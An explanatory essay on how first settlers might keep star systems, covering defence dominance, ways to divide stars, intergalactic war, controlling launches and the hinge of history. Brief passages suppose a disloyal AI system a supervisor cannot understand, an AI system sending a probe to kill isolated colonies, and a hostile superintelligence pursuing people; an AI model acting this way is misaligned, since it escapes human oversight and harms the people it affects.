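Reaching a star first is worth little if the next expedition can take it away. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that the first owners of star systems could in principle keep them indefinitely if holding a system takes far fewer resources than conquering it. He calls this condition *defence dominance*, a term from international relations. Some owners might later trade systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

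The first wave of settlement could fix who holds what without anyone planning it. A group that owns an easily defended star keeps it unless the group dies out or gives it up, whereas a ruler who wants to fix the values of the future has to write a constitution and build an AGI to guard it. The officials who share out the stars might not be thinking about the distant future.

Defenders have had the advantage before and lost it. MacAskill gives castles and trenches as examples. The essayist Gwern notes that defence was stronger than attack in the First World War, whereas the only defence against nuclear bombs is to dig very deep. MacAskill answers that civilization will eventually discover every useful technology. If defenders still have the advantage then, no new weapon will come along to change it.

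### Dividing a thousand stars

MacAskill mentions three ways to share out the stars: let whoever arrives first keep them, auction them, or divide them by some principle. Suppose three groups on Earth are about to settle a thousand equally good star systems. The Guards own most of the launch sites, the Merchants have most of the money, and the Farmers make up most of the population.

| | Guards | Merchants | Farmers |
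|---|---|---|---|
| Share of launch capacity | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of wealth | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| Share of population | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Systems if the first to arrive keeps them | 700 | 200 | 100 |
| Systems if the highest bidder gets them | 250 | 650 | 100 |
| Systems if every person gets an equal share | 100 | 200 | 700 |

The first-come result assumes that everyone starts on the same day and that no two groups aim for the same star. But probes that leave the same place at the same speed arrive in the order they left. If the Guards could build a thousand probes and launch them a month early, they would get all thousand systems. A small head start could therefore matter more than a large lead in launch capacity.

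An auction would permanently divide the stars according to who held wealth on the day of the sale. If the Farmers' share of wealth doubled over the next decade, holding the auction ten years later would give them 200 systems instead of 100. The seller could compensate the losers by dividing the proceeds equally among everyone on Earth, but the losers would probably spend their share long before the stars burned out.

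Someone has to choose the rule for a planned allocation, even if planning sounds fairer. The Farmers would get about 333 systems if each group received an equal share, and 700 if each person did. If digital copies counted as people, the Merchants could buy enough computers to become the majority before the count. MacAskill warns that even a principled procedure could turn out badly if the principle is misguided.

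The Guards would also have to accept 100 systems when they could have taken 700. Defence dominance helps the Farmers, because once their colonies have built defences, the Guards can't easily take them. The others would need to restrain the Guards only until those defences are built.

Later gifts need not change much. Suppose the Guards eventually feel guilty and give the Farmers a tenth of their stars. The Farmers then have 170 systems if the first to arrive kept them, 125 after an auction, and 710 under the plan. Trade may not erase these differences either. The economist Ronald Coase argued that when bargaining costs nothing, a resource ends up in its most valuable use, whoever owned it first. But value in this argument means what people are willing and able to pay, and in a settled galaxy most of what anyone could pay with is stars.

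However, even slow transfers add up if they continue in the same direction. A group that gave away 1% of its stars every million years would have about 0.004% of them left after a billion years, which for the Guards is less than one star. The first distribution can last only if owners are reluctant to part with their stars as well as able to defend them.

### Borders without fixed values

If one group gets every star and its values never change, the result is universal value lock-in. If several groups divide the stars, secure borders can at most produce a fixed division of values, and only if each group keeps its own. The Farmers could hold the same 700 systems for a million years but convert to the Merchants' religion halfway through, which would change the distribution of values without changing who owns what.

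MacAskill treats defence dominance as a way to reduce disruption from outside. It doesn't help owners control what they or their successors will want. Secure borders could even make value drift easier. A country on Earth that loses interest in its army may lose territory, but a colony that nobody can invade can adopt any philosophy without that risk.

Defence dominance helps a ruler on Earth by protecting loyal colonies from rebels and Locusts, but it also protects rebels from the ruler.

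A reader of MacAskill's Forethought summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asks whether rival immortal institutions would bring back natural selection by destroying one another until the survivors looked nothing like the originals. If defence takes few enough resources, war can't eliminate anyone, so this kind of selection stops. A slower kind could continue, because owners who buy stars and never sell them would gradually acquire more. Selection would then favour possessiveness, and those owners' other values might spread with it by accident.

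### When nobody can call the colonies back

If the Guards, Merchants and Farmers left in different directions without agreeing on anything, they would permanently lose any way to coordinate the whole civilization. *AGI and Lock-in* describes this loss as one kind of lock-in event.

The difficulty is greatest between the fronts. If two waves advance in opposite directions at 99% of the speed of light, and settlers on one front radio the other a century after launch, the message takes nearly 20,000 years to arrive, and the reply arrives almost 4 million years after launch. Settlers who stop near Earth can talk to each other much sooner, but they can't speak for people at the fronts. A fleet sent after a wave never catches it if both have the same top speed.

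This rules out any arrangement that needs everyone's consent, such as leaving one galaxy unsettled forever or banning an experiment that could destroy everyone. Before launch, the three groups could still agree on a treaty and equip every probe with AI systems to enforce it. MacAskill's condition is that each side can verify that the other's military and police systems will obey the treaty, so each group would have to inspect the others' probes before they left.

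If conquest were easy, one group might later force the colonies it could reach to coordinate, even though negotiation had failed. So whether independent settlement permanently rules out a common authority depends partly on distance and partly on whether defenders have the advantage over attackers.

### War between galaxies

Millidge (2025), an AI researcher who says he is not a physicist, works through a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda. Each side controls the energy of its entire galaxy and has the best technology that known physics allows. He considers lasers, fast projectiles and invasion ships, and concludes that a prepared defender wins.

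A galaxy-wide laser would use swarms of solar collectors around every star in the attacker's galaxy to power beams that converged on a spot a few hundred kilometres wide in the defender's galaxy. Almost nothing in between would absorb the light. Millidge puts the combined power at about 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. (He gives ten microseconds, but his figures imply a hundred times longer.) The defender would have no warning, because no sign of the attack could arrive before the beams.

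But gunners in Andromeda see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam needs another 2.5 million years to get there. Stars move predictably enough to hit after that long, but a space habitat with an engine can change course. If it changes its speed by just one metre per second soon after the gunners' last view of it, the beam will arrive to find it about 160 billion kilometres from where they expected, or a thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

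Projectiles can correct their aim on the way. They don't need explosives, because a kilogram moving at 90% of the speed of light carries as much energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT. However, they travel slower than light, so a defender who sees the launch has some time to react. The formula for a radio message overtaking a probe also gives the length of this warning.

| Distance of the attacker | Warning at 50% of light speed | At 90% | At 99% | At 99.9% |
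|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri | 4 years | 6 months | 16 days | 1.5 days |
| 100 light-years | 100 years | 11 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years | 2,500 years |

These warning times are upper limits, since the attacker would try to hide the launch among its other industrial activity and keep the projectiles cold and dark. Defenders could surround their galaxy with telescopes, radar outposts and thin clouds of dust that would damage incoming projectiles and make them glow. Millidge thinks this contest favors the defender but isn't certain.

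Defending against a projectile takes much less energy than launching it, because the defender only has to make it miss. If lasers give a projectile moving at 90% of light speed a sideways speed of one metre per second while it is still a light-year away, it will miss by 35,000 kilometres, nearly three times the width of the Earth. Even if the push came from light pressure alone, it would take less than a hundred-millionth of the launch energy, provided that all the light hit the projectile. The projectile can steer back, but its fuel is limited, while the defender's lasers can run on starlight.

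Invasion ships are worse for the attacker because they have to stop. Even an engine that turned its fuel into light with perfect efficiency would need more than three tonnes of fuel to stop each tonne of ship from 90% of light speed. The exhaust would point toward the defenders, possibly for thousands of years. Any ship that survived would have to build an industry from scratch among people who already had one, and its reinforcements would be millions of years away.

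The attacker could also prepare for millions of years by mapping the other galaxy, then send trillions of projectiles early enough to arrive at the same moment as the lasers. Millidge expects such an attack to devastate a civilization that had built everything around its stars. A cautious civilization would dismantle its stars for hydrogen and spread itself over billions of habitats on random orbits, with spare factories and sensors hidden among them. This would waste energy and slow down large minds, because their parts would be farther apart, but an attacker would find very little to aim at.

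Millidge therefore thinks that conquering a prepared galaxy would take more resources than the galaxy was worth, though an attacker that hated the defenders might fight anyway. The analysis is informed speculation about machines that don't exist yet, and it doesn't cover weapons nobody has thought of. The argument from distance is its most reliable part, because old information will make any weapon harder to aim.

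### Neighbouring stars

MacAskill's argument concerns star systems, and Millidge finds that defence is only slightly favoured between neighbouring systems. For a gunner at Alpha Centauri, the same habitat would be only 270,000 kilometres out of place, less than the distance to the Moon, compared with 160 billion kilometres for a gunner in Andromeda. Defenders would also get days of warning rather than millennia. But an attacker with one star like the Sun would have much less power. It would need the star's entire output for several days to blow apart a planet like the Earth, though it could burn the surface much sooner.

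Millidge expects that when rival colonists reach a galaxy at about the same time, they will fight a brief war that leaves one side holding the whole galaxy. Wiblin, who presents the analysis for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly describes each galaxy as belonging to whoever colonised it first. He thinks a land grab lasting a few million years would settle who gets almost all the galaxies.

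If this is right, the thousand stars in the example might not stay divided. The Guards could start with 700 and fight until they held all thousand. A division between galaxies would be much safer, so planners who wanted the Farmers' share to last should perhaps give them a galaxy of their own. Giving each group a compact region of the Milky Way would help for a while, but the stellar motions that Wright and colleagues describe would eventually mix the regions.

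To hold a system securely, the first group to arrive also needs a lead over its rivals that is longer than the time it takes to fortify the system. A probe that has just landed has no telescopes or lasers, and perhaps one small factory. If it needs ten years to build defences and a hostile probe lands after two, the second arrival could still win.

### Whether colonies would fight

In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Torres expects conflict to be very hard to avoid because colonists will diverge into species with different minds, languages and religions. These species will find it increasingly difficult to understand each other, and some may doubt that the others are conscious. Torres expects this to lead to a *security dilemma*, in which one side arms itself out of fear and the other sees the weapons as a threat, even though both want peace.

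People on Earth can escape this by creating a state with a monopoly on force, which Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. Torres thinks no Leviathan could work between the stars. A ship travelling to the planet Gliese 581 d at a quarter of light speed would take about 80 years, and news of its safe arrival would take another 20 to reach Earth. Deterrence would fail as well, because with billions of species, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish. A peaceful colony might then attack a neighbor out of fear of what the neighbor could do later.

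The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that human aggression comes from natural selection, so beings who design their own descendants should be able to leave it behind. But the security dilemma doesn't require aggression, because two calm, reasonable machines could face it if each knew the other might gain by striking first. Ćirković grants that different goals and ideologies could cause conflict, though he thinks Torres has to show they would lead to war.

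His argument about logistics is better. He thinks defenders of a planetary system would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supplies and the ability to concentrate their forces. They could also destroy anything worth stealing apart from the star itself. And there would be little reason to attack a defended star while billions of others had no defences. Even if colonists had settled 99% of the galaxy, at least a billion stars would remain. This last reason for peace disappears once every star has an owner, and MacAskill's division would have to last from then on.

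Ćirković makes an exception for a huge technological imbalance but considers one very unlikely between human factions. He also dismisses Torres's idea of weapons that destroy whole galaxies. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take at least tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, equivalent to turning more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that a security dilemma is mildest when defence has the advantage and everyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Millidge's analysis supports the idea that defence has the advantage between galaxies, but not that the weapons could be told apart. The lasers that deflect projectiles can also burn planets, and they look much like ordinary equipment for sending power around a galaxy. Distant colonies would therefore have reasons to distrust each other but little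 to gain from acting on that distrust. Torres's fears are much harder to dismiss between neighbouring stars, where it is also doubtful that defence has the advantage.

Torres credits the political scientist Daniel Deudney's then-forthcoming book *Dark Skies* as the inspiration for the argument. Rendall quotes Deudney in *Space settlement and the time of perils*. Deudney worries that weapons will be powerful enough to saturate the small inhabited parts of the Solar System. Until they are also fast enough to match its larger distances, he expects the Solar System to resemble "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". He says beams from giant lasers might cross the inner Solar System about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth, but distances in the outer Solar System and beyond would prevent even lasers from striking almost instantly.

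Earth would be especially exposed in such a war. According to Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare*, Crawford and Stephen Baxter of the British Interplanetary Society point out that Earth's strong gravity would speed up any meteor an enemy launched at it. Deudney's concerns and Ćirković's confidence are largely compatible, since most of the danger Deudney describes comes while everybody still lives around one star. A war at that stage could decide who gets to launch the probes.

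Rendall doubts that distant settlements would have much to fight about. Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war, presumably because they have little to do with each other, and some scholars think barriers such as the Amazon have kept peace in South America by giving countries fewer reasons to fight as well as fewer ways to fight. Rendall also compares interplanetary war to war between Europe and the Americas when crossing the ocean took too long for war to be worthwhile. But Europeans eventually built better ships and conquered most of the Americas, so the comparison is less reassuring than it seems.

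### Attacks by radio

Rendall is answering the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that settling space probably won't reduce the risk of human extinction enough to guarantee a long future. One reason for doubt is that spreading out protects people only against disasters that strike one place at a time. Rendall quotes a passage from Ord that lists correlated risks, including disease, war, tyranny and the locking in of bad values. Ord thinks unaligned AGI and vacuum collapse are almost completely correlated across planets.

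Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Nobody could see it coming or defend against it. Ćirković points out that physicists don't know whether it is possible. If it is, a single colony could destroy what everyone owns, however hard conquest was. It could also demand stars in exchange for not doing so, which would move borders without any fighting.

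Hostile software and persuasive ideas also travel at light speed, and sending them takes far fewer resources than sending a fleet. The probes MacAskill describes would be well equipped to receive them, because one of their first jobs on arrival would be to build radio telescopes and listen for further instructions. A colony can use cryptography to check that a message comes from Earth, but that doesn't help it tell whether a clever argument from somebody else is manipulative.

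Ćirković agrees that harmful ideas would spread more easily by radio than by invasion, much as religions now rely on television preachers rather than crusades. He expects resistance to these ideas to improve too, as it does with computer viruses. Millidge thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage in software because cryptography strongly favors them. His case for defence dominance doesn't cover persuasion, where he assumes a unified civilization that corrects its own errors. Finnveden and colleagues suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution could prevent designed computer viruses by stopping anyone from making them, but this works only if the institution controls everyone who might make one.

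Colonies could also refuse to receive messages. Rendall expects that some groups would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons and cut off contact, perhaps using their own superintelligent AI systems to block messages. One commenter objected that an AI system determined to kill these groups could send a probe, which would work even if they weren't listening. Rendall answered that few attackers would have a motive to seek out such isolated groups, and that distance would again favor the defenders as long as they had kept the technology to detect an approaching probe.

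An isolated colony would miss whatever it might have learned from the others, so most colonies would probably keep listening. Suppose that the Merchants broadcast an argument that converts nine colonies in ten, and the other hundred escape conversion because they never turned on their receivers. Those hundred could be enough for Rendall's purpose, but the original division of values would be gone. The Merchants' values would govern 900 of the thousand systems, even though every colony still held its own star.

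## Whether one actor could control every launch

Rival groups can divide the stars only if more than one of them leaves. If a single government has defeated its rivals before the first launch, it can decide who goes, and the people it keeps at home can't found colonies that distance would protect from it. Colonies might still diverge later, but they would all start with values the government had chosen. A lot therefore depends on whether anyone could gain control of every launch before somebody else left.

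### Keeping everyone else at home

According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a dominant institution might need to control weapons, people's ability to leave, and possibly the spread of some ideas. It might need to control leaving because people who left could build their own civilization until it was strong enough to threaten the institution.

The most thorough precaution would be to have a loyal AGI watch every person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that hardware about as powerful as a human brain rented for around $10 an hour in 2022, and expect the price to fall a lot. They suspect that much lighter surveillance would be enough. Nobody can settle another star without a powerful launcher and a probe that can build a factory, so the institution could watch for those and leave most people alone. Disloyal AI systems would be harder to police, because a supervisor may not understand what a more capable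 system is doing. The institution might have to ban any AI more capable than its own.

Finnveden and colleagues think unauthorized departures would probably stop being dangerous once the institution had sent out its own probes and controlled all the accessible resources in space. Anyone who left without permission would then find every star occupied. But controlling those resources takes much longer than launching the probes. A probe that leaves today for the far edge of the Milky Way can't secure anything there for at least 71,000 years.

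In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg describe two ways fugitives could escape. A criminal or oppressed group could head for the edge of the reachable universe so fast that it would be impossible to catch by the time anyone worked out its direction. Or a large number of people could scatter in every direction at once. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the best way to prevent this is to send "police probes" to most of the universe first. Even a government with no use for other galaxies might therefore occupy them with probes, solely to stop anyone else from settling there.

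### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out what it would take to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to build anything that occurs in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task.

The energy comes from the Sun. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into space, where they turn it into thin mirrors. The mirrors orbit the Sun and send back more power, which speeds up the mining. Together they form a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of collectors that captures most of the Sun's light. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of this light becomes useful power, that half of Mercury is suitable material, and that each batch takes five years to process and put in place. Under these assumptions, the machines take 31 years to dismantle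 Mercury and remove most of it in the last four.

The *replicator* is the part of the probe that builds everything on arrival. An acorn weighs about a gram and builds an oak tree that makes more acorns, so Armstrong and Sandberg think 30 grams is reasonable for a replicator with an AI system and mechanical arms. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a cautious design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

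Launchers near the Sun can get a probe up to speed, but it has to carry its own fuel to stop. If the replicator has mass *m*, the whole probe needs a launch mass of

*M* = *m* × ((1 + *v*)/(1 − *v*))^(1/(2*u*)),

where *v* is the probe's speed and *u* is the effective speed of its exhaust, both as fractions of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg put *u* at about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. A fission probe that has to stop from half the speed of light weighs 31 tonnes. From 80% of light speed, it would weigh 32 million tonnes.

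Some probes will hit dust on the way. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

*R* = e^(*dAρ*),

where *d* is the distance, *A* is the area of the probe's front and *ρ* is the density of dangerous grains. If the probe can fold itself into a shape with a front of one square centimetre, the most distant galaxies need about 31 probes each. Armstrong and Sandberg round this up to 40 for every galaxy. For slower probes, two are enough.

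| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch mass of each probe | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kilograms |
| Speed | 50% of light speed | 80% | 99% |
| Galaxies targeted | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Number of probes | 231 million | 1.5 billion | 165 billion |
| Total energy in joules | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 5.3 × 10²⁹ |
| Time for the swarm to supply it | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
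| The same with 500-tonne replicators | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

The times allow for launchers that waste half their energy, but they don't include making the probes and launchers. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, so their totals are lower than Ord's. A similar launch could cover the Milky Way, which has more stars than there are galaxies within reach but can be settled at much lower speeds.

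### What could slow the launch down

Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of their plan. Their fission rockets get 90% of the energy the reaction could in theory provide. With half that efficiency, each probe would weigh about 9,500 tonnes and the launch would take nearly six days instead of half an hour, which is still very fast.

Dust could do more harm. If there were ten times as much of it, their formula would require about 700 trillion probes for each of the most distant galaxies. They warn that this much dust would make it difficult to reach anything outside the Local Group. That seems too pessimistic, because by the same formula 31 probes per galaxy would still be enough out to about 1.3 billion light-years.

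The Milky Way is much dustier than the space between galaxies, so Armstrong and Sandberg concede that probes may be unable to launch to other galaxies directly from the Sun. They might first have to build bases a few kiloparsecs (roughly 10,000 light-years) outside the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg rightly say that this adds little time on a cosmic scale. But a government that wanted to control every launch would have to keep its rivals at home for another 10,000 years, or get them to use the same bases.

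Whether one actor could control every launch depends most on the mass of the replicator. With 30-gram replicators and fusion rockets, the launch takes a few hours, which is too short for anyone who notices it to build a competing swarm. With one-tonne replicators, it takes 23 years. With 500-tonne replicators, the actor would have to control the entire Sun for more than 5,000 years.

However, a quick launch also helps small groups. Somebody who controlled 1% of the swarm could send the same fusion fleet in 25 days, and somebody with 0.1% could send it in about eight months. A group that only wanted to escape would need far less, because launching and fuelling a single antimatter probe takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ joules, roughly what humanity now uses in four days. So a government that owned nine-tenths of the Sun's output would not control every launch unless it also controlled what everyone did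 with the remaining tenth.

### How a short lead could become permanent

In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill argues that a single country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority by seizing unowned resources in the Solar System. The Sun gives off around two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so anyone who captured a large part of it could outgrow all rivals without fighting them.

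On Earth, a country that industrializes late can often catch up by copying the leader's methods while the leader's growth slows. In space, the leader's growth might not slow until no sunlight is left to claim.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the area of the mirrors doubles every seven months on average. If two countries built swarms at this rate from separate supplies of material, and neither interfered with the other, the country that started first would stay ahead by the same factor until they had captured all the light.

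| Head start | Leader's swarm compared with the rival's | Leader's final share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times as large | 53% |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 65% |
| 1 year | 3.4 times | 77% |
| 2 years | 12 times | 92% |
| 4 years | 135 times | 99% |

A rival could catch up by investing more at the start, but this quickly becomes expensive. In an example from *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a country that responds four years late to a $500 million project has to spend $40 billion to catch up. The leader could also put its mirrors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's. Competitors would then keep moving inward until their mirrors overheated.

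The post suggests that a builder might try to get a four-year head start by pretending to mine asteroids, since thin mirrors are very hard to see from Earth. Its author is only about 20% sure that this could work, and not for long. One reader objects that everyone with the necessary technology would start at once, because waiting even a year would be like a country deciding not to grow its economy for a century. Another says that today's space industry is to the one required as a medieval blacksmith is to a modern battery factory. Closing that gap quickly would take a program larger than Apollo, which nobody could keep secret.

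A third reader doubts that space adds much to the danger. There may be so much room for growth on Earth that the leader in AI would become dominant before it needed to expand into space. In that case, it would already have won by the time it seized the Solar System, and it would control the launches as well.

### Whether later probes could overtake

Even a government that launched first could lose the race if somebody later built faster probes. Suppose that the first probes travel at speed *v*₁ and the later ones leave *T* years afterward at speed *v*₂, again as fractions of the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the later probes arrive first at every place farther away than

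*T* / (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) light-years.

| Speed of the first probes | Speed of the later probes | Overtaking distance if they leave 10 years later | If they leave 1,000 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 80% | 13 light-years | 1,300 light-years |
| 50% | 99% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 99% | 42 | 4,200 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 11,000 | 1.1 million |

If a government launched probes at half the speed of light and lost control of Earth a thousand years later, new probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could overtake them and claim most of the Milky Way. The slower probes could also reach only about 3% of the galaxies that the faster ones could, by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for fission and antimatter probes.

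Probes launched first at 99% of light speed are fairly safe from being overtaken within the Milky Way, since even a radio message would have to leave within about 700 years to pass them. But faster rivals could leave up to 10 million years later and still reach a galaxy a billion light-years away first. To secure the most distant galaxies, a government would therefore have to launch at very nearly the highest possible speed or keep controlling departures for a very long time.

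The faster probes might belong to the same government that launched the early ones. Better engines would then help it replace its own probes, and overtaking would threaten its position only if somebody else could launch. But even after launching first, the government would still need to keep control at home, at least until probes stop getting faster.

### Forbidding anyone to leave

A government that feared divergence might forbid anyone to leave. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects the authorities to want either to ban colonies or to control them tightly, because independent colonies could let their populations explode and their values drift, and their businesses could outcompete industries at home. Independent colonies would also lower the status of the people who ran the central government.

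He thinks tight control would be very hard. A colony that has to wait years for approval can't get much done, and distant colonists could take part in government as equals only if everyone else waited for their votes. A single group can defeat a ban by escaping and continuing to expand, even if a million others stay at home.

For a 90% chance that nobody escapes in a million years, the chance of an escape each year can be no higher than about one in ten million. Few human prohibitions have been nearly that reliable. Ming China ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s and restricted private sea trade for long periods, but smugglers traded anyway, and the Europeans who later arrived by sea had never been subject to the ban.

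A ban on leaving the Solar System would be easier to enforce in some ways, because fast launches are hard to hide. An electromagnetic gun that accelerated a probe at a million times the strength of Earth's gravity would need a barrel about 56 million kilometres long, roughly the distance from the Sun to Mercury, to reach 99% of light speed. Lasers could avoid the long barrel but would need very powerful beams. Slow launches are easier to hide, but the government could overtake the escaping craft. If they left at half the speed of light and the government noticed ten years later, its own probes, travelling at 99% of light speed, would arrive first at any star more than about 10 light-years away. Only about ten star systems are closer than that.

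But the government would have to know where the fugitives were going. If it didn't, it might have to send probes to every star in their path, which would mean settling space after all.

A government could probably enforce a ban on launches for a million years only with AI systems that stayed loyal that long. If it had such systems, it could put them on probes, so it would have much less reason for a ban. A ban would still make sense if the government trusted its AI systems under close supervision but not on their own around another star, though it might worry that aliens would take what it had left empty. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that this fear gives even civilizations with no wish to expand a reason to claim the universe first.

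A temporary ban is easier to defend. Ord has recommended that humanity spend a long time on the hardest moral questions before it spreads to the stars, and the delay would put very few galaxies out of reach. MacAskill, in the same Forethought essay, also wants to delay large-scale settlement, and he suggests that agreements about space should expire unless renewed. His example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began with interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States because they were temporary.

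### Keeping several actors in the race

Several states could be ready to launch before any of them became dominant. They might then find it easier to stop each other from launching than to win. Mirrors half a millimetre thick and launchers millions of kilometres long would be easy targets, so a state too weak to launch by itself might still be able to block everyone else until it got a share.

MacAskill argues for sharing on the grounds that, when the total is enormous, a country should much prefer a certain 80% of it to an 80% chance of everything and a 20% chance of nothing. With a thousand stars, both options give 800 on average, but few governments would risk ending up with none to gain another 200. A ruler who wanted a single set of values everywhere might take the gamble, since even 999 stars would count as a failure.

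The hard part is making sure nobody cheats. Even a short head start could win every star, so an agreement would have to cover launch dates as well as shares, and each side would need inspectors at the other's launchers. A speaker on the 80,000 Hours podcast suggested that, while everyone still lives on one planet or just above it, people might want to agree on what should hold for all their descendants.

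The main existing agreement, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, bars countries from appropriating outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Read literally, this rules out a national claim to Mercury or Alpha Centauri, but it doesn't clearly stop a company from taking what it finds there. American law lets companies own what they mine from asteroids, and MacAskill says it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty. The treaty also doesn't mention ownership of sunlight. According to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, seizing power with a Dyson swarm is currently completely legal.

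The treaty also has no police force, and a country can withdraw with a year's notice. A state spending 25 years building a swarm could leave well before finishing it. The treaty could still be useful while no state is strong enough to ignore the others, because it gives them a shared reason to object to a land grab.

MacAskill recommends adding to space law now, while few people care about it. A new treaty could require international agreement for travel beyond the Solar System, or allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. Restrictions could also take effect automatically, for instance once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. He thinks such clauses could pass with little opposition because negotiators consider rapid settlement extremely unlikely.

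Crawford would go further and give the United Nations more responsibility for space, or create a World Space Agency, with federal forms of government to follow. This could prevent any one country from controlling the launches. However, an agency that licensed every launch would itself control them all, and so would anyone who took over the agency. A federation would be safer if its members kept their own launchers, but then the ban on unauthorized launches would be harder to enforce.

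### Between AGI and the first launch

The time available to arrange any of this is very uncertain. MacAskill thinks widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to improve itself rapidly. He guesses that decision-makers may realize it is coming only a few years before it happens. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that construction of a Dyson swarm will start between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when AGI arrives, and will take between 20 and 60 years. When a reader asked for the reasons, the author called this a subjective opinion based partly on unpublished modelling. The reader pointed out that a million-tonne colony that doubled in size every month could take Mercury apart in about four years, provided that it could get rid of the heat.

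A short interval before launches became possible would give the leader in AI less time to subdue everyone else, so more than one group might launch. Those groups would also have less time to negotiate and would probably leave without a treaty. A long interval would allow careful agreements about who gets what, but it would also give one government decades to subdue the others and make such agreements unnecessary.

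## What follows for how decisive the AI transition would be

The AI transition is the period in which people build AGI and stronger systems, and power on Earth shifts as a result. If it ends with one government controlling every space launch, the people alive at the time may affect more of the future than anyone before or after them. If a dozen groups leave for the stars, or if the colonies' values later change, those years could matter much less, though how much less depends partly on what "matter" means.

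### Pivotal times and influential times

In his chapter on the hinge of history, MacAskill distinguishes two ideas that are easy to confuse. A time is *pivotal* if a lot of what happens later depends on it. Its *influentialness* is how much expected good somebody can do by spending a unit of resources then, rather than investing it. (Expected good counts each possible result in proportion to its probability.)

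He imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape humanity's entire future but could not have known it. That time was pivotal but not influential, because nobody could have used the chance on purpose. By contrast, someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have discouraged him from entering politics, but chose not to, would have been highly influential.

The AI transition might resemble the hunter-gatherer's situation. Suppose an official has to choose between two constitutions for the first probes. One would fill the galaxy with happy people and the other with miserable ones, but nobody can tell which is which. The choice is about as pivotal as a choice can be, yet spending a million dollars to sway the official would do no expected good.

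MacAskill says that the probabilities in his definition are our own, even when we apply it to people in the past. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that ignorance then doesn't reduce the good that past people could have done, but only makes them less likely to have done it. Mogensen considers a repair in which we imagine that people had tried to do the most good, let their own beliefs determine what they chose, and judge the result by our beliefs. By that test, a sincere government with badly mistaken morals could have very little influentialness when it fixes a galaxy's values.

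Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, but he lists shaping a society's lasting values, for example through religious institutions, among the direct opportunities people may have had in 1600. Much of what anyone could do before the first launch falls between these two examples. Persuading the people who will write a constitution to care about strangers, for instance, adds to the present's influentialness only if it counts as spending.

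A donor has to choose between spending now and investing to spend later. At a 5% return, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, which is normally a good reason to wait. But if a government launches probes with unalterable values in year 199, a donor who waits the full 200 years will be too late to influence those values.

### Before anyone has left

Parfit thought the present critical partly because people have not yet settled other planets. "When we have spread out," he said in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, which MacAskill quotes, "it'll be less critical." He said it now seemed fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings. If so, only humans can start a civilization that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and they could still ruin the chance. He wanted people to settle other planets as a precaution against asteroids and similar dangers.

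MacAskill agrees that living on one planet makes the present unusual, partly because a single disaster could kill everyone. Civilization is also small, so a given amount of money or effort is a larger share of the total now than it would be later. If the economy grew a billionfold, a fortune that is now a millionth of it would be a millionth of a billionth of it.

But he warns against overstating this. The yearly risk of a large asteroid impact is only about one in 100 million, and a hostile superintelligence could follow people to other planets. In 2022 he thought people might stay mostly on Earth for tens of thousands of years, and mostly within the Solar System for considerably longer. Throughout that period, people on Earth could keep influencing nearly everyone, since light crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour. If people stayed in the Solar System for ten thousand years after an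 AI transition, more than 300 generations would have the chance to undo its results, unless a ruler had already used AI to stop them. That chance would disappear if launches followed soon after AGI, as MacAskill now thinks they might.

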